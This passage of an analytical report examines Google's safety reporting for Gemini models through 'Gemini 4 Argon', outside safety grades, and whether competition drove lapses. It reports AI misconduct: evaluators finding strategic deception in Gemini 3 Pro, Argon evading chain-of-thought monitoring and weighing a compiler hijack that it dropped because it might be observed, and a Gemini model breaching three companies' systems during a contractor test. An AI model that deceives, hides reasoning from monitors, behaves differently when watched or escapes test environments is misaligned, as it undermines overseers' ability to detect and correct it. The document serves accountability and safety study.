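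Argon is a harder case because Google released it in two steps. The cyber defenders had the model for 13 days before the report appeared. On October 13 Google opened the model to developers, businesses and paying subscribers. Kavukcuoglu's post announcing the wider release is stamped 16:00 UTC. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post explaining Google's approach to safety, is stamped 18:00.

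The timestamps show when the posts went up, but the report's cover gives only "October 2026". Google may therefore have put the report online earlier in the day, but there is no evidence that it came out before wider access began. The gap was small in practice. Seventeen minutes after the first post, Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode* still found no sign of the model on a paid account.

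Two hours make little difference to safety, and nobody was going to read 217 pages in that time. For customers or governments to use the report in deciding whether to rely on Argon, Google would have had to publish it some days ahead. It had a good opportunity during the 13 days of restricted access.

### What did Google disclose about Gemini 3 Pro?

In its card of April 16, 2025, Google had promised reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon", but gave no results. The card for Gemini 3 Pro was about as short, but Google also published a separate document on severe dangers. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines each critical capability level and describes the tests, their results and the findings of outside testers.

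**Cyberattacks.** Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. The Gemini 2.5 models solved six, but the scores are not strictly comparable because the new model also had better tools, including web search. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts on two of the challenges, but Google counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

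Few of the old challenges remained unsolved, so Google and a contractor had built 13 harder ones, each simulating a complete attack in several stages. Gemini 3 Pro could not finish any of them. Google's conclusion that the model was below the critical level is reasonable, but it depends heavily on this failure, and Google called the results preliminary. Google also did not say how far the model got, which matters because a model that fails at the last stage of an attack is much closer to the critical level than one that fails at the first.

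Google reported an experiment on manipulation with 610 people recruited online. Some talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. The researchers measured whether people changed their opinions and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

The chatbot influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more influential than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In other tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, even when it was told only to help someone make a decision. Google found no sign that this made the model more persuasive and said it would keep monitoring this.

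Experts played attackers at each stage of a weapons project and compared the model's help with what they could find on the internet. The model mostly saved them time. Its answers on nuclear topics were generally accurate and usable but added little to what was already online.

Google also drew on a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which tested whether language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with biological work in a real laboratory. Such a trial provides much better evidence than an exam, because laboratory work depends on practical skill that people rarely write down. Google called the early results useful but did not say what they were.

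**Deception.** Evaluators outside Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts agreed that users might occasionally encounter this behavior, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at hiding what it did. It had passed only one of four stealth tests and three of 11 situational awareness tests.

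Google deserves credit for publishing the contractor's finding, which it could have kept private. Google's reassurance is sound for Gemini 3 Pro, but it will no longer hold once a deceptive model becomes good at hiding. Less than a year later, Google could no longer rule out that Argon was developing that ability.

The appendix covers another problem that the April card had not mentioned. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, for instance by deliberately doing badly to avoid seeming dangerous. Google found several transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro worked out that it was in an artificial setting, but none in which it deliberately underperformed. In one training run, faced with a nonsensical situation, the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading" and added a table-flipping emoticon.

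### Outside testers before the launch

The outside tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost certainly come too late to affect its release. For Gemini 3 Pro, outsiders tested an earlier version that Google considered similar to the final one, and Google used their findings in deciding whether the model had reached a critical level. Their findings could therefore have affected the launch, and that is probably a bigger improvement than the extra pages.

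Google did not name the testers in the report. But SiliconANGLE (2025) named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode on launch day, and Google DeepMind (2025) listed the same three in December. Google had taken five months to name these firms for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

UK AISI also seems to have had access to Gemini 3 before its release. In a written question to the government in January 2026, an MP treated this access as fact and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided the same. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who answered, said the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament. He did not dispute that Google had provided access. If UK AISI did have the model before release, Google had fixed what critics of its conduct in March considered its worst fault.

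Google still did not publish the scores that correspond to most of its alert thresholds, so readers could not check its claim that a result was "substantially below" one. It attributed the launch decision only to "Google's internal decision making processes", whereas the April card had named the Responsibility and Safety Council.

The results for everyday harms were hardly better than in April. Google again compared the model only with its predecessor and gave no underlying rates. Violations of its content policies fell by 10.4 percentage points in response to text but rose by 3.1 points in response to images. As with the 2.5 models, Google said that where the model did worse, the cause was mostly false alarms and minor violations.

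### The new threshold for biological and chemical weapons

Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for CBRN weapons in August 2025, the first Gemini model to do so. Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Google did not say when it finished that analysis, so people may have been using Deep Think before then.

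Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the threshold, even though it did better than Deep Think on some biology tests, notably one about planning gene cloning. Its score on another, about troubleshooting virology experiments, had not changed significantly. Google had moved the threshold in the September 2025 version of its framework, which it said was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" because it considered how much additional harm a model would probably cause and not only what the model could do.

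There is a good case for this change. A model may contain a lot of biological knowledge without making an attack any more likely, and a warning that every such model triggers is not much use. Google also kept the safeguards in place as a precaution, so the change did not leave users with a less protected model.

In *Gemini 3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Google was relying on the model's lack of practical laboratory knowledge and had no good plan for noticing when that changed. He had asked Gemini 3 to assess the decision and agreed with the gist of its answer, "scientifically defensible but structurally risky". The laboratory trial partly addresses his objection, since it measures practical help directly. But the trial used older models, and each new model could make its results obsolete.

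The recalibrated rules eventually produced a warning in October 2026, when Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the critical level for biological weapons. The new standard was therefore strict enough for a model to trigger, though it is impossible to say whether the old one would have given a useful earlier warning.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Flash models

Google went back to brief summaries with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, also by thezvi, criticizes Google for giving no details of the tests it ran under its framework. Google reported gains in AI research and misalignment, some of them impressive, but said the model was too inconsistent to reach the relevant levels. The post says that both Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had reached "several" alert thresholds. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro records only one, for cyber, and ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert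 Threshold Disclosure* found the same one in the 3.1 Pro card.

A short summary may be enough for an update that crosses no new threshold, but readers need the results to check that the update was small. In July 2026 Google DeepMind still listed only one full safety report on its website, for Gemini 3 Pro. A reader of the April 2025 promise might have expected more regular reports.

The Flash models are a growing problem for this system. Google shipped four of them in 106 days, the last two only three weeks apart (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). It would be hard to write 25 careful pages about each model at that pace, let alone arrange outside tests. These are also the models most people use. Gemini 3.5 Flash became the worldwide default in AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, in May 2026.

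In 2025, Google reserved outside tests for its most capable models, which made sense while Flash models were clearly weaker. But by early September 2026, Shao reported, Google's best performer on a widely watched index of AI ability was Gemini 3.8 Flash. On one coding test it passed about 74 percent of runs, roughly the same as Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Opus 5. The "Flash" label describes a model's speed and price, and is no longer much of a guide to how dangerous the model might be.

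### What did Google find in Argon?

In its summary of the Argon tests, which thezvi quotes, Google said it could not rule out that the model without safeguards was "approaching" two critical levels, one for high-impact cyberattacks and one for biological weapons. It said the same of the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

The word "approaching" is weaker than it may sound. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google used a separate label for a model that it "cannot rule out being at" a critical level, and it would treat such a model as if it had reached that level. Only a model that has reached the level needs a safety case before release, so it matters whether Argon had reached it. According to thezvi, who called the presentation of the thresholds "very sloppy and confusing", this was hard to tell.

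Google also added three assessments that it had not published for earlier models. They cover how far AI has automated Google DeepMind's own research, the overall risk that people lose control of a model, and whether Argon tends to act against its instructions. According to the contents list of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, and some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved.

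In its safety report, Google stressed the lack of acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with how it had promoted Gemini 3.8 Flash to customers six weeks earlier. It said then that AI agents working in long loops had "further accelerated" the model's development by repeatedly testing and refining it, and one of its researchers called the model a giant leap for self-improving AI, Shao reported. Both accounts could be true, since agents may speed up one task without speeding up the whole process.

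The results on monitoring are more worrying. Google's main protection against a deceptive model is to monitor its chain of thought, which Google called one of its most effective techniques. Google found 99.98 percent of the Gemini 3 Pro transcripts it checked comprehensible. Argon's reasoning is also readable by default, but thezvi reports that the model can often evade monitoring when it has an incentive to, although doing so somewhat worsens its performance on hard tasks.

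A model that cannot hide its reasoning while solving a difficult problem is less dangerous, so this limitation is a real safeguard, though it may not last as models improve. In April 2026, Google had also removed from its framework the level for models that monitoring can no longer catch, where a finding like this would have been most relevant.

Argon did better on ordinary problems. It made things up less than a third as often as before. It also resisted most attempts to control it through hidden instructions, to which Gemini 2.5 Pro had been seriously vulnerable. The two models may not have been given the same tests, but thezvi considered Argon's resistance world class.

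### Can readers interpret 217 pages?

Although thezvi liked the report's length, he found it frustrating to use. He often had no way to tell what its scores meant. He also accused Google of choosing comparisons so that Argon always won, comparing it with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others. The clearest case was sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear.

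Google may have had honest reasons to use both models for comparison, since 3.8 Flash was the most recent and 3.1 Pro the closest in type, but it could have printed both columns each time. Its presentation of the first Gemini in 2023 had a similar problem, because it compared exam scores obtained by different methods.

These complaints come from one blogger, who also thought the decisions themselves were reasonable, so it would be unwise to treat them as conclusive. But they don't depend on his authority, because anyone with the report can check which model Google chose for each comparison.

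The allocation of space is also odd. Google gave the danger of cyberattacks as its reason for restricting Argon, but the chapter on them is only seven pages long, plus part of a later chapter on safeguards, while the chapter on manipulation is 15 pages long. According to thezvi, Google kept its description of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. Some vagueness is legitimate, because a detailed account of a filter would help people get around it.

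A deeper problem is that Argon is much better than earlier models at noticing when it is being tested. In one transcript, it considered hijacking a compiler, the program that turns code into software, but decided against it because it reasoned that it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. That reason might not apply when it thinks no researcher is watching. According to thezvi, there was evidence both for and against the idea that this awareness distorted the test results. Only better tests, not longer reports, might solve this problem.

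### Did a test result change a release?

On September 30, Google released Argon only to members of its Fairwind Program, which provides governments and trusted organizations with models that have advanced hacking skills. It had an obvious commercial reason to release the model to everyone, because its previous flagship was months late. The Indian Express reported that Google limited access because of Argon's cybersecurity abilities. Google said the model had found a flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide that exposed patients' personal information and that other leading models had missed. The company planned to use early testers' feedback to improve the safeguards before giving anyone else access.

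This is the best evidence that a finding altered a Google release. Google also took extra time to test Deep Think in 2025, but in this case it already knew that the model was unusually good at hacking. Google said in its October summary that it had added safeguards in response to the increase in ability.

Google may also have restricted the release to avoid a dispute with the US government, as the Indian Express wrote. Anthropic had got into one over its Mythos models, which had similar skills, and the Pentagon ended up blacklisting the company. Google said it was taking part in the government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Concern about either hackers or the government would have led to a restricted release, so the release alone isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

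The restriction also lasted only 13 days, after which anyone in the United States could use Argon for $20 a month, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Google had said that wider access would begin with paying developers and subscribers to its top plan, which costs at least $100, but it gave subscribers to the cheaper plan access on the same day. Two weeks may have been enough if the safeguards were nearly ready. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what Google changed during that time and how well the safeguards had worked on September 30.

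Google had used the same approach on a smaller scale in early September. It released a cybersecurity version of Gemini 3.8 Flash only through Fairwind and sold the ordinary version to everyone. This is a practical compromise, because defenders get the stronger tool and attackers have to get around the safeguards.

The other releases provide little evidence of this kind. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro with safeguards for cyber and CBRN risks, but the outsiders' finding on deception did not visibly delay it. Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it dropped in favor of Argon. It discarded internal versions of the model over quality, because they were not enough of an improvement over Flash, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Shao cites. There is still no public example of Google abandoning a finished model because of its safety test results.

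### The Irregular test

In May 2026, a Gemini model entered three companies' systems while Irregular, a contractor, was testing it. Google confirmed the incident only later.

Google's improvements in publishing would not have made it report the incident sooner. Google publishes model cards and safety reports when it releases a model, but an accident during a test can happen months before or after a release. Its framework sets no deadline for reporting such accidents. The framework's provision for informing the authorities covers only models at a critical level, and a model below that level can still get into a company's network.

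Delaying disclosure of such an incident also does more harm than publishing a model card late. A company whose systems a model has entered must find out what the model read or changed, and fix the vulnerability before somebody else uses it. Other developers also need to know, since they may be running similar tests with the same weakness. Waiting a little for good reasons, such as giving the companies time to repair their systems, can justify withholding the details, but not the fact that an incident happened.

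The risk of such accidents grows as the tests improve. Google learns more from a hacking test if the model has realistic tools and targets, and it had already added web search for Gemini 3 Pro. But the more a test resembles a real attack, the more damage the model can do if the barrier around the test fails. When it announced Argon, Google said it had "hardened" its test environments by isolating and sealing them before high-risk training or tests begin. This is the right precaution against such accidents, provided contractors must follow it too.

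## Did Google's safety practice follow its place in the race?

Google's safety practice followed its place in the race only loosely. Google was behind when it rushed out Bard and when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. But it was also behind while it prepared the much better reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. New laws explain the better reporting at least as well as Google's position does, and the closeness of the race better explains why Google and its rivals weakened their promises to pause.

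### When was Google in front?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This makes it possible to compare models released years apart, even when some of the older tests have become too easy for the newer models.

By this measure, Google trailed for more than two years after ChatGPT's release. GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14, 2023, a week before Bard opened, held the record for 352 days. The record then passed between Anthropic and OpenAI models. In February 2025, Google's flagship, Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 135.6, about seven points below OpenAI's o1.

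Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on March 25, 2025 with a score of 144.9 and held it for 22 days, until OpenAI's o3 passed it on April 16. By coincidence, Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that same day, so the model had no safety document throughout Google's first lead.

Google led again from November 18 to December 11, 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro. In early December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red, three years after Google had declared one. OpenAI regained the lead with GPT-5.2.

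Those two periods add up to 45 days in more than three years, but short leads are normal. The record changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and a typical lead lasted about seven weeks. The Decoder took these frequent changes as a sign that competition had become much fiercer since GPT-4.

In 2026 Google fell behind again. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within a point of the record when Google released it on February 19, but by June OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was about six points ahead of it. Google did not release its next flagship until the autumn.

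A second measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, shows a similar pattern for that year. OpenAI and Anthropic led it for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. On October 28 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and claimed first place with a score of 59. But thezvi complained in *AI #192* that the public could not yet use Carbon, and he judged that Argon had not been fully at the frontier. By December, in *AI #197*, he was calling OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

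The exact dates of these leads are somewhat uncertain. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the margins of error overlap, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1. It also worked out the ranking later, so Google's managers could not have consulted it in March 2025. They would have judged their position from other rankings and their own tests.

### What grades did outsiders give Google?

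The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded Google DeepMind four times in its AI Safety Index.

| Edition | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D+ | 1.55 | 2nd of 6 |
| July 2025 | C- | 1.76 | 3rd of 7 |
| December 2025 | C | 2.08 | 3rd of 8 |
| July 2026 | C | 2.01 | 3rd of 9 |

United Nations University called the first results "brutal". Anthropic came first with a C and has come first in every edition since, but no company has yet scored above a C+.

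The institute's staff collect public documents and send each company a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area and then averages the six areas.

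Google's score on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* rose by about half a point in the first year, but part of that came from answering the institute's questions. Such openness has some value, but it doesn't make a model safer. OpenAI overtook Google in July 2025 partly because it had published its whistleblowing policy and shared information for the index, according to Hardin's *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (2025). By December Google had completed the questionnaire and described its own whistleblowing policy, and the *AI Safety Index* (2025) listed both as progress.

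Google's grades in each area are more informative than its total. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Google rose from C to B- on information sharing and fell from C+ to C on safety frameworks. Its other four grades did not change. This fits Google's practice in those years of publishing more about its models while promising less about what it would do if one proved dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) praised Google for marking AI-generated content, for matching its security measures to RAND's levels, and for extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use. It criticized Google for having no formal audit and for paying its outside testers. One reviewer said Google had effectively voided the commitments to pause in earlier versions of its framework. Reviewers also faulted Google over the lawsuits about deaths and self-harm connected with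 Character.AI, the chatbot company that two of LaMDA's creators founded after leaving Google.

Most importantly, the Future of Life Institute wrote that it "remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". Google may have such a body and not mention it, but there probably isn't one, because Google's own account of its process gives the launch decision to executives.

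Some of Google's competitors have similar arrangements. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and a reviewer found that Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions.

### How far can the grades be trusted?

The institute cannot verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company's grade could therefore be too high if it tests badly but writes good reports, or too low if it is careful but secretive.

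Small changes in score between editions mean very little. Google's score fell by 0.07 points in July 2026, after two experts had left the panel and one had joined. The institute had also added measures on major safety incidents and military uses of AI. Both probably lowered Google's score, since it has been sued over its chatbots and has given up its ban on weapons. The lower score therefore doesn't show that Google became less careful that winter.

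The institute also campaigns for AI regulation, and low grades help its case. Max Tegmark, its president, said in July 2025 that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and that binding safety standards were the only solution. When the next edition came out, he again blamed a lack of regulation for the companies' failings, as Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States.

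Two of the 37 measures concern the institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the questionnaire, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably decline to sign that statement and still test its models well.

These are reasons to discount the letters more than the comparisons. A panel of experts, not the institute, sets the grades and applies the same standards to every company. An organization that wanted to embarrass the whole industry would also have little reason to rank Google below OpenAI.

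A second rater, the research group SaferAI, scores companies' published safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. Its ratings are a limited check on the institute's grades, because the institute uses SaferAI's list of criteria and some of its evidence to grade frameworks.

Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments is a better comparison. They ranked Google among the best companies at about the time the institute's panel gave Google a D+. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had disclosed what they promised to, while the panel asked whether their precautions were good enough for the danger.

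### Four explanations

There are at least four plausible explanations for Google's lapses, and they predict different things.

- **Being behind.** If companies cut corners to catch up, Google should have done worst when it was furthest behind and better as it closed the gap.
- **A close contest.** If the pressure comes from having rivals a few weeks away, leaders should cut corners too, and Google should not have improved while the race stayed tight.
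- **Politics and law.** If governments set the level, several developers should have slipped at about the same time and recovered as new rules took effect.
- **Size and the definition of a release.** If the trouble lies in how a large company labels and processes its products, the lapses should cluster around "experiments" and minor updates, whatever Google's rank.

More than one of them may be true, and they need not all apply to the same lapse.

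### Did Google cut corners because it was behind?

The best evidence that Google's safety practice followed its place in the race comes from 2023, because it includes testimony about motive as well as suggestive timing. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's top lawyer reportedly told senior reviewers to fast-track AI projects, and the company then released Bard over two reviewers' objections.

After that the explanation has a problem, because Google was still behind when its staff tested and documented Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the models that took the record. The relevant measure is therefore how far behind Google was at the time, which the table shows using Epoch's scores for the main model Google had before each release.

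| Release | Google's previous flagship | Leading rival | Gap in points | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 135.6 | o1, 142.7 | 7.1 | First card after 22 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 146.2 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.5 | 4.3 | Card and 25-page report on the day |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.4 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.9 | 2.4 | Card with a short summary |
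| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 155.1 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 (June) | 6.2 | Card and 217-page report on the day of wider release |

The first two rows fit the explanation, since Google did better when the gap was smaller, but the last two don't. Google published its longest report when it was almost as far behind as in March 2025, and one of its thinnest when it was closest to the record. The gap had probably grown between June and Argon, because OpenAI had since released GPT-6 Astra.

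Argon is the strongest counterexample to the claim that trailing makes Google careless. Although the flagship model was months late, Google gave it only to selected cyber defenders for the first 13 days. thezvi, in *AI #190*, called the safety report that followed "robust", though he found faults in it on a close reading.

Anthropic is another counterexample. No Anthropic model held Epoch's record between mid-September 2024 and the end of 2025, yet Anthropic received the institute's best grade in all three editions from that period. A company can evidently trail its competitors in the race without doing worse than them on safety.

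Sergey Brin's memo of early 2025 is sometimes cited as proof that Google was cutting corners to catch up. In late February the New York Times reported that Brin had told Gemini staff that 60 hours a week was best for productivity, and that he thought Google could win the race to artificial general intelligence if they worked harder. According to other press reports, he also complained that Google's products had too many filters and said the company should trust its users more.

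The memo shows that one of Google's founders wanted more speed and fewer restrictions a month before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, and it is good evidence of the mood at Google. It also fits Google's later statement that it had trained the 2.5 models to refuse fewer harmless requests. But the memo is weak evidence about the missing model card, because much of the work on Gemini 2.5 Pro must have been finished by the time it was written, and filters have little to do with whether a company publishes its test results.

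It also doesn't show whether Brin was worried about Google's rank, because a founder whose company was narrowly ahead might have written much the same thing.

### Was the contest too close for anyone to be careful?

Other developers also published safety reports late, which supports this explanation over the previous one. OpenAI's o1 model held the record when the company launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025, but OpenAI took just over three weeks to publish the tool's safety report. xAI's Grok 4 scored level with OpenAI's o3 when it was released in July, but its model card is dated August 20, about six weeks later. Within six months, the leader (OpenAI), the company chasing it (Google) and a newer challenger (xAI) had all released products without documenting their safety on time.

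The experts who graded the companies that July thought competition was a large part of the problem. They worried that companies seemed to be giving safety a lower priority, or defining it too narrowly, "in pursuit of performance and market advantage", as Hardin put it.

Competition also explains the retreat from promises to pause. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned these promises, and some had made theirs depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as an erosion of the voluntary system before governments had replaced it with anything durable. The leaders retreated too, which suggests that being behind was not the cause. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

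Hassabis has said he would support a pause in developing the most advanced models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option. But according to the Future of Life Institute, their support depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that each can verify. None of the companies has offered to stop first. The condition is sensible if stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival, but it lets each company continue for as long as the others do.

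The closeness of the race cannot explain why Google began publishing its reports more promptly, because the race was no less close after the spring of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google documented on the day of release, held the record for only a day longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro had. The standard version of GPT-5.2 then beat it by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error.

The difference may be how much keeping each promise slows a company down. A company that pauses could lose the lead within weeks, while one that publishes a report on time mostly has to start writing it earlier. Competitive pressure would then weaken the most burdensome promises first. This is conjecture, but it fits Google's grades, which fell for its framework and rose for information sharing.

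A close race also reduces the value of a good report. Google announced Carbon 15 days after it published its 217-page report on Argon, and thezvi thought Carbon had largely invalidated his review of Argon. A customer or regulator who needed three weeks to study the report would have finished after Carbon was announced.

### Did governments set the standard?

The dates from early 2025 fit this explanation well. On January 20, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. On February 4, Google removed its ban on weapons and made its promised "hold" on dangerous models optional. A week later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Between February and July, OpenAI, Google and xAI released products before publishing their safety reports.

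Still, the first of those dates may be partly a coincidence. Google must have been working on its new framework before Trump took office, since 15 days is very little time to rewrite such a policy. More likely, the change of government made Google less worried about how officials would react to what it had already drafted.

But the law then began to tighten. On August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act began imposing duties on developers of general-purpose models. Google had signed the EU's code of practice, which commits signatories to sending regulators a safety report by the time they put one of the most powerful models on the European market. California passed its own reporting law, SB 53, that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

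Google's record improved over the same months, first with Deep Think in August and then with Gemini 3 Pro in November. The Future of Life Institute found that five other companies had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

Google had not been eager for rules of this kind. In December 2025 the institute urged it to lobby less against state regulation of AI safety, and the following summer a reviewer called the company "largely uncooperative on policy". Because Google opposed such laws, any increase in what it published once the law required it would be better evidence for this explanation than if it had asked for them.

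But regulation doesn't fully explain the timing or content of Google's disclosures. Deep Think's card is dated August 1, the day before the European duties began, so Google may have been preparing for them but was not yet bound by them. Under the code of practice, the full report goes to regulators, so the code does not by itself explain why Google gave the public 25 pages on Gemini 3 Pro. And Google released one of its thinnest disclosures, the summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro, seven weeks after SB 53 took effect.

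The same laws also affected companies differently. xAI fell from a D to an F between the last two editions of the index. Mistral, the leading European AI company, came last in July 2026 although it is based in the EU, which has the strictest rules. A law can require a document, but making the document any good takes enforcement, and the EU could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026.

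No law explains the improvement in outside testing either. As far as is known, UK AISI got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release but to Gemini 3 Pro beforehand, and neither EU nor California law requires a company to give a British agency early access. A more likely cause is the parliamentarians' letter, which Google had to answer in public less than three months before Gemini 3 Pro came out, though Google may have decided on the change before the letter appeared.

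The new rules have barely addressed the two weaknesses that reviewers criticized most. SB 53 requires a developer to have a safety framework but largely lets the developer decide how strict it is, so Google can comply while setting thresholds that nobody can measure. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits, and reviewers have found no sign of such an audit at Google DeepMind.

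### Did size and the word "experimental" cause the lapses?

Google defended its handling of both Bard and Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the releases experimental. It was far behind when it released Bard and about to take the lead when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that its rank made little difference.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a "preview", a label that stops short of general availability, but it no longer treated the label as a reason to wait and published a card and a full report on launch day. That makes the label look more like an excuse for a late report than the reason for one, as the missing card for Gemini 2.0 Flash had already suggested.

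Google's size better explains some of the gaps. It builds models for Search, its chatbot, its cloud customers and outside developers, and a team that writes careful reports on the largest models can easily fall behind on the rest. The short summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro fits this explanation, because Google treated the model as an update to Gemini 3 Pro.

However, OpenAI and xAI also had late reports, so a company doesn't have to be as large as Google to have them. Google's size could still make late reports more common there, or it might make them less common, because Google can more easily afford the staff to write reports on time.

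### What can one company's history prove?

Google's history disproves the simple rule that a company always cuts corners when it trails and becomes careful when it leads. Argon is an exception to the first part, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception to the second, because it had no model card during the 22 days it held the record. It is much harder to establish what caused each lapse.

The question is hard to answer partly because there are so few cases. Google has made perhaps half a dozen major releases since ChatGPT. Between the poorly handled one in March 2025 and the well handled release of Gemini 3 Pro that November, Google narrowed the gap with OpenAI, the European duties began, California passed its law, parliamentarians complained and Google rewrote its framework. Any of these might have been enough to bring about the improvement, and the November release doesn't show which one did.

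The evidence is also limited because most of it concerns publication. The dates on Google's documents are public, but the dates of its tests for severe dangers mostly are not. If Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro thoroughly in March 2025 and was only slow to write up the results, its testing may never have followed its place in the race.

The three companies that have held Epoch's record since GPT-4, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also have the best safety grades. Three explanations fit the grades equally well: success may give a company the money and confidence to be careful, famous companies may face more scrutiny, or the skills needed to build a strong model may also be useful for testing it.

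Evidence about motive would be more useful than another set of grades. The case for competitive pressure is strongest for Bard because there are accounts of what Google's leaders said before its launch. Nobody has described the equivalent discussions about Gemini 2.5 Pro. A dated record of its tests, or notes from the meeting where Google approved its release, would show whether the company weighed the missing report against the chance to take the lead.
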